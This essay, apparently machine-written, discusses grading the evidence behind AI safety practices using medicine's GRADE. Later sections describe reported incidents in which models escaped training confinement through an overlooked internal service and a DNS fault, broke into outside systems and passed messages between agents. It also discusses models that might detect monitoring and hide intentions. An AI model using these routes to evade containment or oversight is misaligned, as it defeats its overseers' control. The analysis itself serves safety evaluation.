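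The formula also assumes that people choose each new password at random. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* with old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at a university that required a change every three months. Many people made small, predictable edits, such as raising a number by one. The researchers' software could work out 41% of new passwords from an old one within seconds if it had a stolen file to test its guesses against. For 17% of accounts, it needed no more than five guesses at the login page.

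NIST's password advice had spread in the meantime. In *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip* (McMillan, 2017), Bill Burr, who wrote the advice in 2003, said, "Much of what I did I now regret." He had wanted data on real passwords, but NIST's administrators refused to let him see any, so he relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s.

In 2017 NIST told organisations not to require periodic password changes, and said they should force a change only if there was evidence that the password had been compromised. This reversal came 32 years after the Defense Department's guideline and seven years after the university study. In 2025 NIST strengthened "should not" to "shall not". The payment card industry's standard still calls for a change every 90 days in some systems that rely on a password alone.

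Under the grading scheme for AI practices, the evidence against password expiry was decent but indirect. The university study measured how easily software could guess new passwords, and did not compare break-ins at organisations with and without the rule. The case for expiry relied on a formula, without any measurements of how people choose passwords. If a grade had been printed beside the rule in 1985, every later reader would have known that those measurements were missing, and Burr might have been more hesitant to repeat the rule.

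It is harder to say whether that would have ended the rule sooner. Auditors were checking for it, and a manager who dropped it would have taken the blame for the next break-in. Cardiology guidelines reverse opinion-based advice more often than well-supported advice, but that may only be because weakly supported advice is more often wrong. A grade would probably help most if auditors had to take it into account, for instance by accepting a company's reasons for departing from a rule whose evidence is graded very low.

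### Do graded guidelines improve outcomes?

Clinical guidelines themselves seem to do some good. *Effect of clinical guidelines on medical practice* (Grimshaw and Russell, 1993) reviewed 59 evaluations. All but four found that doctors' care moved significantly toward what the guideline advised, and nine of the 11 that looked at patients' outcomes found an improvement. *Effects of evidence-based clinical practice guidelines on quality of care* (Lugtenberg, Burgers and Westert, 2009) reviewed Dutch studies and found better care in 17 of 19. Patients' outcomes improved in six of nine, but only slightly.

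These studies tested guidelines as a whole, so they can't show what the grades contributed. A guideline might help simply because it is clear and gives every doctor in a hospital the same instructions. To isolate the effect of grades, a trial would have to give some doctors a guideline with grades and others the same guideline without them. No large trial appears to have done this and tracked patient outcomes.

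A version for AI would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give 200 people who write or enforce safety standards the same draft, with grades on half the copies, and ask which rules they would keep, test or drop. If the grades did not change the answers, there would be little reason to pay for them. If people with graded copies dropped every rule marked "very low", that would be alarming, since many of those rules may be sensible.

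### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

AI researchers disagree about how much evidence of a risk policymakers should need before acting on it. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) adds that policymakers also need to know what scientists agree on. Research papers generate evidence, and Bommasani regards the International AI Safety Report as the best available attempt to synthesise it. He found no established process for forming a consensus, and proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, create one.

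His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scientists who write its reports meet repeatedly and try to reach reasoned agreement without voting. Where they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard phrases tied to numerical likelihoods, and they can set out alternative interpretations in the report. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. NeurIPS could start more modestly, with a standing working group, a track for policy papers, and debates with a survey of researchers before and after.

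Bommasani mentions GRADE as a sign that public health has a more mature way of deciding which evidence is credible. Grading would fit into his scheme between synthesis and consensus. For example, European law requires developers of the most powerful models to run evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which evaluations those are. A panel could grade the evidence that each evaluation measures what it is supposed to. The law's cost to developers would remain a political question. He also accepts the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus can play down extreme possibilities.

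In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to the 2024 article and to politicians and investors who had made similar demands. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but warn that requiring a lot of evidence before acting can prevent people from ever gathering it. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers even advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could help the other side in court.

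They also cite earlier calls to wait for more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a physicist made a similar argument against climate policy in 1990. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article more carefully, but they don't refute it. Likewise, the tobacco industry's misuse of an argument shows that AI companies could misuse it too, but it doesn't show whether a particular AI rule has enough evidence behind it.

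They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how developers do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since many of these produce evidence. They list 15 process rules, including requirements to register models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and have outsiders assess risks. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared had fully adopted a requirement for outside risk assessment, though China, the EU and South Korea had partly adopted one.

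Casper and colleagues say that the downsides of process rules are usually far smaller, and that registering a model, for example, requires little more than paperwork. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of these downsides, so a grader would call it expert opinion. The distinction is also less clear in practice, because a law that forbids release until an outside assessor has finished is a process rule but can still keep a product off the market.

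The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The 2024 article also favoured registration and incident reporting, and its high standard of evidence applied only to highly committal policy. They still disagree about whether to restrict dangerous models before the evidence is good. The answer depends on whether a mistaken restriction would do more damage than a mistaken delay.

GRADE lets a panel strongly recommend a safeguard even when the evidence for it is weak, but a lobbyist could quote "very low certainty" to a legislator without mentioning the recommendation. A panel could reduce this risk by also grading the opposite claim, that the model is safe without the safeguard. In most cases the evidence for that claim would be no better, and the lobbyist would have to explain why the company should get the benefit of the doubt.

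### Evidence that nobody has produced yet

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about checking companies' claims is premature. She works on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, and her concern is the risk of humanity losing control of AI. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company has made a set of claims that covers all the important questions. She thinks far more concrete evidence is needed first, from the companies and from outside investigators who work like scientists and form their own hypotheses.

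She wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Companies would learn how their rivals handle the same problems, in enough detail to try the methods themselves. They can seldom learn this much through private channels, for legal and social reasons. Outside scientists, who have much less to gain from faster development than company staff do, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, and would notice if a company had hired a lenient one.

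The lowest provisional grades for AI practices support Cotra on this point. They are low mostly because nobody has run the relevant studies, and grading can point out that gap but not fill it.

A law could require developers to fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included whether safety testing before release should be mandatory in a list of possible questions (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The British MPs' November report, *Guardrails for growth*, counted the lack of proof of safety before release as one of the gaps in the UK's arrangements. The committee points out that under voluntary cooperation, nothing has to happen if officials and a company disagree about a model's safety.

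The first gap the MPs list is that the UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Without such a definition, nobody could say whether a developer's test results were sufficient. A grader could report with moderate certainty that a safeguard stops 95% of attacks, but somebody else has to decide whether 95% is enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gives that decision to the government, accountable to Parliament.

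### Who would grade, and who would pay?

Good graders need to understand AI experiments, see the developers' data and have no stake in the result. Few people meet all three conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The update says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

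The first large result came three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held around 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. That is roughly six months of one person's work on one question at one company. Australia's COVID-19 taskforce needed the equivalent of 11 full-time staff to keep one country's guidelines up to date, so a body that graded every important safety practice would have to be much larger than METR's team.

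In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

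The objection about authority seems the strongest, because a company that can end the arrangement can do so after a bad review, and both sides know this. The objection about social ties seems weaker. METR had already said publicly that Anthropic's February report failed to support its conclusion. One wouldn't expect that from a reviewer beholden to the company, although a reviewer without those ties might have been harsher.

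An experiment in India suggests that it might help to make auditors independent of the companies they audit and to check their work. In Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal readings as legal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly selected some plants for a different system. Each of these plants had a randomly assigned auditor who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, and the plants polluted less.

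The same design would suit AI. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, a public body would assign graders by lot, and a second team would regrade a sample of the practices. The evidence for this design is indirect, since smoke from a chimney is much easier to measure than the safety of a model, and far fewer people could grade AI experiments than could test a chimney. With so few graders to choose from, a lottery might keep picking the same few people who are close to the industry.

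Graders also have to see results that developers don't publish. METR saw such results for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

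Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, raised the redactions with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on November 30, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham had just proposed four principles for AI, including transparency and checks by independent experts, who might work inside the companies. He replied that he had been talking to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

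Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss in this case, because METR was studying how the company speeds up its own research, and rivals could copy those methods. The same reason would apply to far fewer of the results needed to grade safety practices. Knowing how often a classifier stops an attack doesn't help a rival build a more capable model, though details of the attacks that got through could help criminals.

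Where secrecy is justified, a panel could publish two grades, one for the public evidence and one for everything it had seen. If a safeguard were graded low on the public evidence and moderate on all the evidence, readers would know that the case for it depended on material they could not check. A lower grade on all the evidence than on the public evidence would be even more informative, but a developer with the power to redact would be tempted to block it. The right to publish both grades would therefore have to be written into the contract or the law before the grading began.

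Graders can ask for a hidden result only if they know it exists. Because companies had registered their antidepressant trials with the US Food and Drug Administration, researchers could count the ones that never appeared in journals. AI developers could similarly record each major safety test in a confidential register before running it, listing the question, the model and the result that would count as a failure. A grader could then compare the register with the published reports and ask what had happened to the unreported tests.

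## What would evidence grades miss?

A confidential register of safety tests would let graders see results that developers now keep private. It would not help them judge evidence about disasters that have never happened, attackers who change tactics, or safeguards that work only alongside others. Doctors have debated versions of most of these problems, and some of their answers apply to AI.

### Parachutes, and disasters nobody can count

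*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003) is a satirical paper by two doctors who searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They concluded that parachutes appear to reduce injuries but that no such trial had proved it. They were mocking colleagues who dismissed any treatment supported only by observational data. Scientific American quotes their suggestion that the most radical of these colleagues should take part in a placebo-controlled parachute trial.

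People now use the parachute joke as an argument. One speaker at a US health agency's meeting prepared a slide about the paper in case of questions about diagnostic accuracy, with a note that "not every question needs to be answered through rigorous study". That is true, but diagnostic accuracy is a poor example of such a question. Nearly everyone who falls from a high-flying aircraft without a parachute dies, and nearly everyone with a working one lives. GRADE raises the rating for an effect that large, so a panel could rate the evidence for parachutes high without a trial. Very few treatments or AI safeguards have such obvious effects on the outcome that matters.

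In 2018, researchers from Harvard, the University of Michigan and UCLA ran a trial of parachutes. They screened 92 aircraft passengers and enrolled 23, of whom 12 jumped with a parachute and 11 with an empty backpack. The aircraft were small and standing on the ground (ENTtoday, 2019), and nobody in either group died or was badly hurt. The researchers' serious point was that when people already believe in a treatment, a trial may attract only those who face little risk without it. AI trials have the same problem. The novices in the laboratory trial produced a harmless virus, and the people who gave up chatbots for two weeks were mostly not in distress. GRADE can handle this, since raters would mark the parachute trial down heavily for indirectness.

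Safeguards against rare catastrophes are harder to grade, because there is no record of past catastrophes to compare against. Suppose each leading developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a safeguard halves it. Researchers would need about 3,700 company-years with the safeguard, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twelve developers, split evenly between the two groups, would take more than 600 years to provide that much data and would cause about 55 catastrophes in that time.

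### When weak evidence can support strong advice

Andrews and colleagues (2013), writing for the GRADE working group, listed five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation on evidence of low or very low certainty. They wrote the list for medicine, so the AI examples in the table are only suggestions.

| Situation | Medical example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Life is in danger and weak evidence suggests a benefit | Give vitamin K to a patient on warfarin who is bleeding into the brain | Shut down a model that seems to be attacking a hospital's computers |
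| The benefit is uncertain but the harm or cost is certain | Don't scan healthy people from head to toe for cancer | Don't refuse every question that mentions a virus |
| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Treat an early stomach lymphoma with antibiotics before surgery | Choose the cheaper of two monitors that seem to catch the same things |
| Two options definitely work equally well, and one may be riskier | Avoid ACE inhibitors, a blood-pressure drug, in women planning a pregnancy | Avoid a training method that may teach a model to hide its reasoning |
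| The benefit is modest and well established, but the harm could be catastrophic | Don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Don't give models live internet access during training |

In AI, the last exception would override the rule in almost every case if a panel asked only whether a catastrophe was possible, because somebody can connect almost any practice to one. Even in ordinary medicine, the WHO's panels often gave strong advice on weak evidence when no exception applied.

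The testosterone example is much narrower than that. There is some evidence of the harm, doctors know that the benefit the patient gives up is modest, and withholding the drug certainly avoids its effects. The exception covers leaving out something dangerous, but many AI safeguards are additions that may not work.

| Measure | Is there some evidence of the danger? | Is the cost known to be modest? | Does the measure remove the danger? | Does the exception apply? |
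|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models without live internet access | Yes, models got out twice in 2026 | Probably | Mostly, if the isolation holds | Yes |
| Refusing step-by-step instructions for a biological weapon | Yes, but weak | Yes, few honest users need them | It removes this model's contribution | Yes |
| Refusing most questions about dangerous viruses | Yes, but weak | No, nobody has measured what biologists lose | Only part of it | No |
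| Halting development at a capability threshold | It depends on the capability | No, the cost could be enormous | Only if rivals halt too | No |

Applied this way, the exception separates a narrow refusal policy from a broad one, as a regulator would want. A "no" in the last column means that the panel needs better evidence or must give conditional advice, not that the measure is wrong.

The exception still fails when both choices could end in catastrophe. A company told to halt may reply that a less careful rival would then reach the dangerous capability first. That would also be catastrophic, and the evidence for it is weak too. Multiplying probabilities by death tolls doesn't help much either. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people counts as eight expected deaths, so an invented disaster could outweigh a measured harm if it were large enough.

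### Attackers who adapt

A grade describes an average effect under the conditions of a study. In medicine, those conditions usually change slowly. An early trial of penicillin against staphylococcus would have deserved a high grade, but most strains now resist the drug. That resistance took years to develop. People attacking a chatbot look for ways around its safeguards and can find one in an afternoon, so a grade for a safeguard can go out of date much sooner.

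A filter that stops 95% of attempts to get weapons information may stop far fewer than 95% of the people who try. If 1,000 people try once each, 50 get through. If one of those 50 posts the successful wording online, the other 950 can copy it, and the filter may soon stop hardly anybody, although neither the filter nor the model has changed. Even without help, someone who can think of 60 unrelated approaches has about a 95% chance that at least one works.

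A panel could deal with much of this by instead grading how long the safeguard withstands skilled attackers who know how it works. Cryptographers have followed a similar principle since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers to assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. Anthropic already reports how many hours people spent attacking its classifiers in its reward programmes. The panel could withdraw the grade as soon as somebody broke the safeguard.

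That outcome is also an incomplete test, since the people who enter a reward programme may be less capable or less patient than a government's hackers. The average still matters, because most people who ask for something dangerous have little skill, and a safeguard that stops them is worth having even if an expert can get past it.

Sometimes the attacker that a safety barrier must stop is the model itself. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that engineered systems follow fixed physics and fixed programs, while an AI system may discover ways to fail that its designers never listed. They write that, for a traditional risk assessor, this is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A barrier's record against last year's models may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will stop this year's.

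### Safeguards in layers

Developers don't expect any single safeguard to hold. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, confining it to a restricted environment, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring.

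Grading each layer of defence separately can mislead a developer about which one to add. Suppose filter A stops 90 of 100 attacks. Filter B stops 80, all of which A already stops. Filter C stops only the 10 that A misses. B would look far better than C in a separate test, but adding B to A stops no more attacks, while adding C stops the remaining 10.

Layers also tempt people to multiply. If each of four layers fails one time in ten, all four should fail together only one time in 10,000. This holds only if the failures are independent. Let *c* be the chance of a situation that defeats every layer at once, and *q* the chance that any one layer fails in all other situations. With *n* layers:

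chance that all fail = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

If the shared weakness occurs in 1% of cases and each layer still fails one time in ten overall, *q* must be about 9.1%.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

The risk with four layers is about 100 times higher than the multiplication suggests, and the fourth layer does almost nothing to reduce it. Adding more layers with the same weakness would never bring the risk below 1 in 100. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each layer's failure rate is 10% in both columns.

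Two of OpenAI's safeguards shared a weakness, an internal service that the company had overlooked. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an unreleased model got around its confinement during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The model wrote files to the service, which supplied software components, and used the files as a message board between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. It also reached the internet through the same service, then broke into systems at Hugging Face.

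An incident in September went better because one layer of safeguards caught what another had let through. A model working on a search exercise used a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes. OpenAI afterwards added blocks in two independent layers.

A model's ability to detect when people are watching would be a more serious shared weakness. Such a model might behave well in tests, leave its intentions out of its written reasoning, and act on them when it judged the monitors least likely to notice. Training, tests and monitoring would then all fail for the same reason.

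GRADE allows a panel to grade a whole package, as in the earlier example of a safety lead combined with a safety document, but there can be too many packages to grade. Four layers that can each be on or off make 16 combinations, and ten make 1,024. A developer could instead test the full set and then remove one layer at a time, which takes five tests for four layers and 11 for ten. This would have shown that filter B was useless. It would probably not reveal a weakness that appears once in 100,000 cases, so somebody also has to study how the layers work and look for parts they share.

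### Knowing how something works

Some philosophers think medicine undervalues that kind of knowledge. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause normally takes both evidence that the outcome differs when the supposed cause is present and evidence that some mechanism connects them. A trial provides the first kind of evidence, while laboratory work, autopsies and basic science often provide the second.

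A randomised trial may not be enough to show that something works. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici reported a trial of prayer for 3,393 patients whose bloodstream infections had ended at least four years earlier. He randomly divided them into two groups and had somebody pray for one of them. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, by margins that chance would seldom produce. Hardly anyone concludes that prayer works backwards in time, because no known mechanism allows it. But GRADE's five reasons for lowering a grade don't include the lack of a known mechanism.

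Understanding the mechanism behind a result also helps people judge whether it will hold in a new setting. This matters more in AI than in medicine, because next year's models may be quite different from today's, while patients' bodies will be much the same. For example, someone who understood why retraining undoes data filtering in language models could have predicted the same result in protein models.

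The heart drugs are a good reason not to let a panel raise a grade merely because a proposed mechanism sounds right. Doctors trusted the drugs because of a mechanism, but their account of it was incomplete, since the drugs could provoke dangerous rhythms as well as suppress harmless ones. The case doesn't refute Russo and Williamson's position, because they ask for both kinds of evidence and the doctors had only evidence of a mechanism.

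GRADE's defenders can add that mechanisms already count when raters judge indirectness, since raters need some idea of how a treatment works to decide whether it will work in different patients. This is fair, but it leaves the matter to the raters' discretion. For AI, a panel could ask how far anyone has traced the mechanism. "Models learn better from reasons than from rules" is still mostly a guess about what happens inside a model, while "A computer with no connection to the internet can't send messages over it" is about as certain as engineering claims get. Even so, OpenAI's supposedly isolated model sent messages in July. The principle was sound, but the computers had a connection that the company had failed to close.

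### Risks that other people bear

Some rules, such as the one on tobacco business plans, depend on a choice of values that no evidence grade can settle. When patients' values vary a lot, Schünemann and colleagues expect a panel to make a weak recommendation, which leaves each patient to decide with a doctor.

Leaving the choice to the patient works in medicine because the patient lives with the result. A virologist who would accept a little more risk for a more helpful chatbot is accepting it for everyone else too. Letting each user decide is therefore not a neutral fallback for safeguards against large-scale harm, and a weak recommendation leaves the decision to the developer. A panel can at least make clear how much of its advice depends on evidence and how much on a view about acceptable risk, so that a government could substitute its own view of the risk without reviewing the evidence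 again.

### Three alternatives

A safety case divides the main claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. OpenAI began using safety cases in the autumn of 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that the company's chief executive said it now writes "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. He said older safety frameworks had mainly covered the release of finished models, not their development.

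OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The company's November document adds a safety review of each model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short.

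People who write a safety case to show that something is safe are not well placed to discover that it isn't. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors, and partly blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

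Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a disaster is by following the sequences of events that could lead to it. In a nuclear power station, assessors might combine the chance that a pump fails with the chance that its backup also fails, and so on through each further failure that leads to core damage. Wisakanto and colleagues want to adapt the method for AI. They accept that nobody can break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, so their assessors place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, which may each cover a factor of ten, and write down the assumptions behind the choice. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

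People can still give the numbers too much weight. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, cannot run controlled experiments on the global climate. Its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Together, these ratings give a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Theory, computer models and measurements can all count as evidence, so mechanisms get more weight than in GRADE. Bommasani notes that the reports can also include comments from dissenting authors or reviewers.

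This language depends heavily on the experts' discipline. An independent review of the IPCC in 2010 found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. AI safety would be especially prone to that mistake, because the specialists surveyed in 2023 almost unanimously supported several practices that nobody had compared with an alternative.

| Approach | What it handles better than grades | What it handles worse |
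|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Layers and adaptive attackers, because the writer must explain how the parts work together | Comparisons between companies, and writers who already believe the system is safe |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Rare catastrophes, by estimating each step towards them | Failures nobody has thought of, and false precision |
| IPCC confidence language | Different kinds of evidence, including mechanisms | Experts who agree for poor reasons |

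### One practice judged in all three ways

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 describes three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computers, and a boundary that cuts off the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. Hardly anyone would advise OpenAI to reconnect the computers, even though GRADE would rate the evidence that this isolation reduces harm to outsiders as very low. That evidence consists of incidents and internal tests with no comparison group.

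In the IPCC's terms, the evidence is perhaps medium, because the mechanism is well understood but the barriers have a short and mostly private track record. Agreement is presumably high, although nobody has surveyed it. An assessor might have high confidence that isolation makes an escape less likely, but low confidence that isolation is enough. OpenAI similarly concluded after July that confinement alone can't hold a highly capable model.

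A probabilistic assessment would break the danger into steps and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets out at least once in a year | Almost certain | 1 in 10 |
| Staff don't stop it in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| It does catastrophic harm | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
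| All three | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |

This range is too wide to show whether the risk is acceptable, but it suggests that research would help most on what an escaped model would do, where the band is widest. The assessor would also have to consider whether a model clever enough to escape would be better than average at avoiding the monitors. If so, 1 in 100 is too optimistic for the second step.

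A safety case would need three supporting claims: the barriers usually hold, monitors detect when they don't, and staff then stop the model before it does serious harm. OpenAI has some evidence for each. The attacks by its own models test the barriers, and the incident in September showed the monitors working. For the last claim, it can cite a central control system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order and also halts it if the system itself breaks down.

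But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. In September a person started checking three minutes after the monitors detected the problem, and the job ran for roughly another two and a half hours. OpenAI's rule for training runs gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so if the rule was already in force, they exceeded the limit by about two hours. A reviewer of the safety case should spend more time on how long people take to decide to use the switch, and less on the switch itself.
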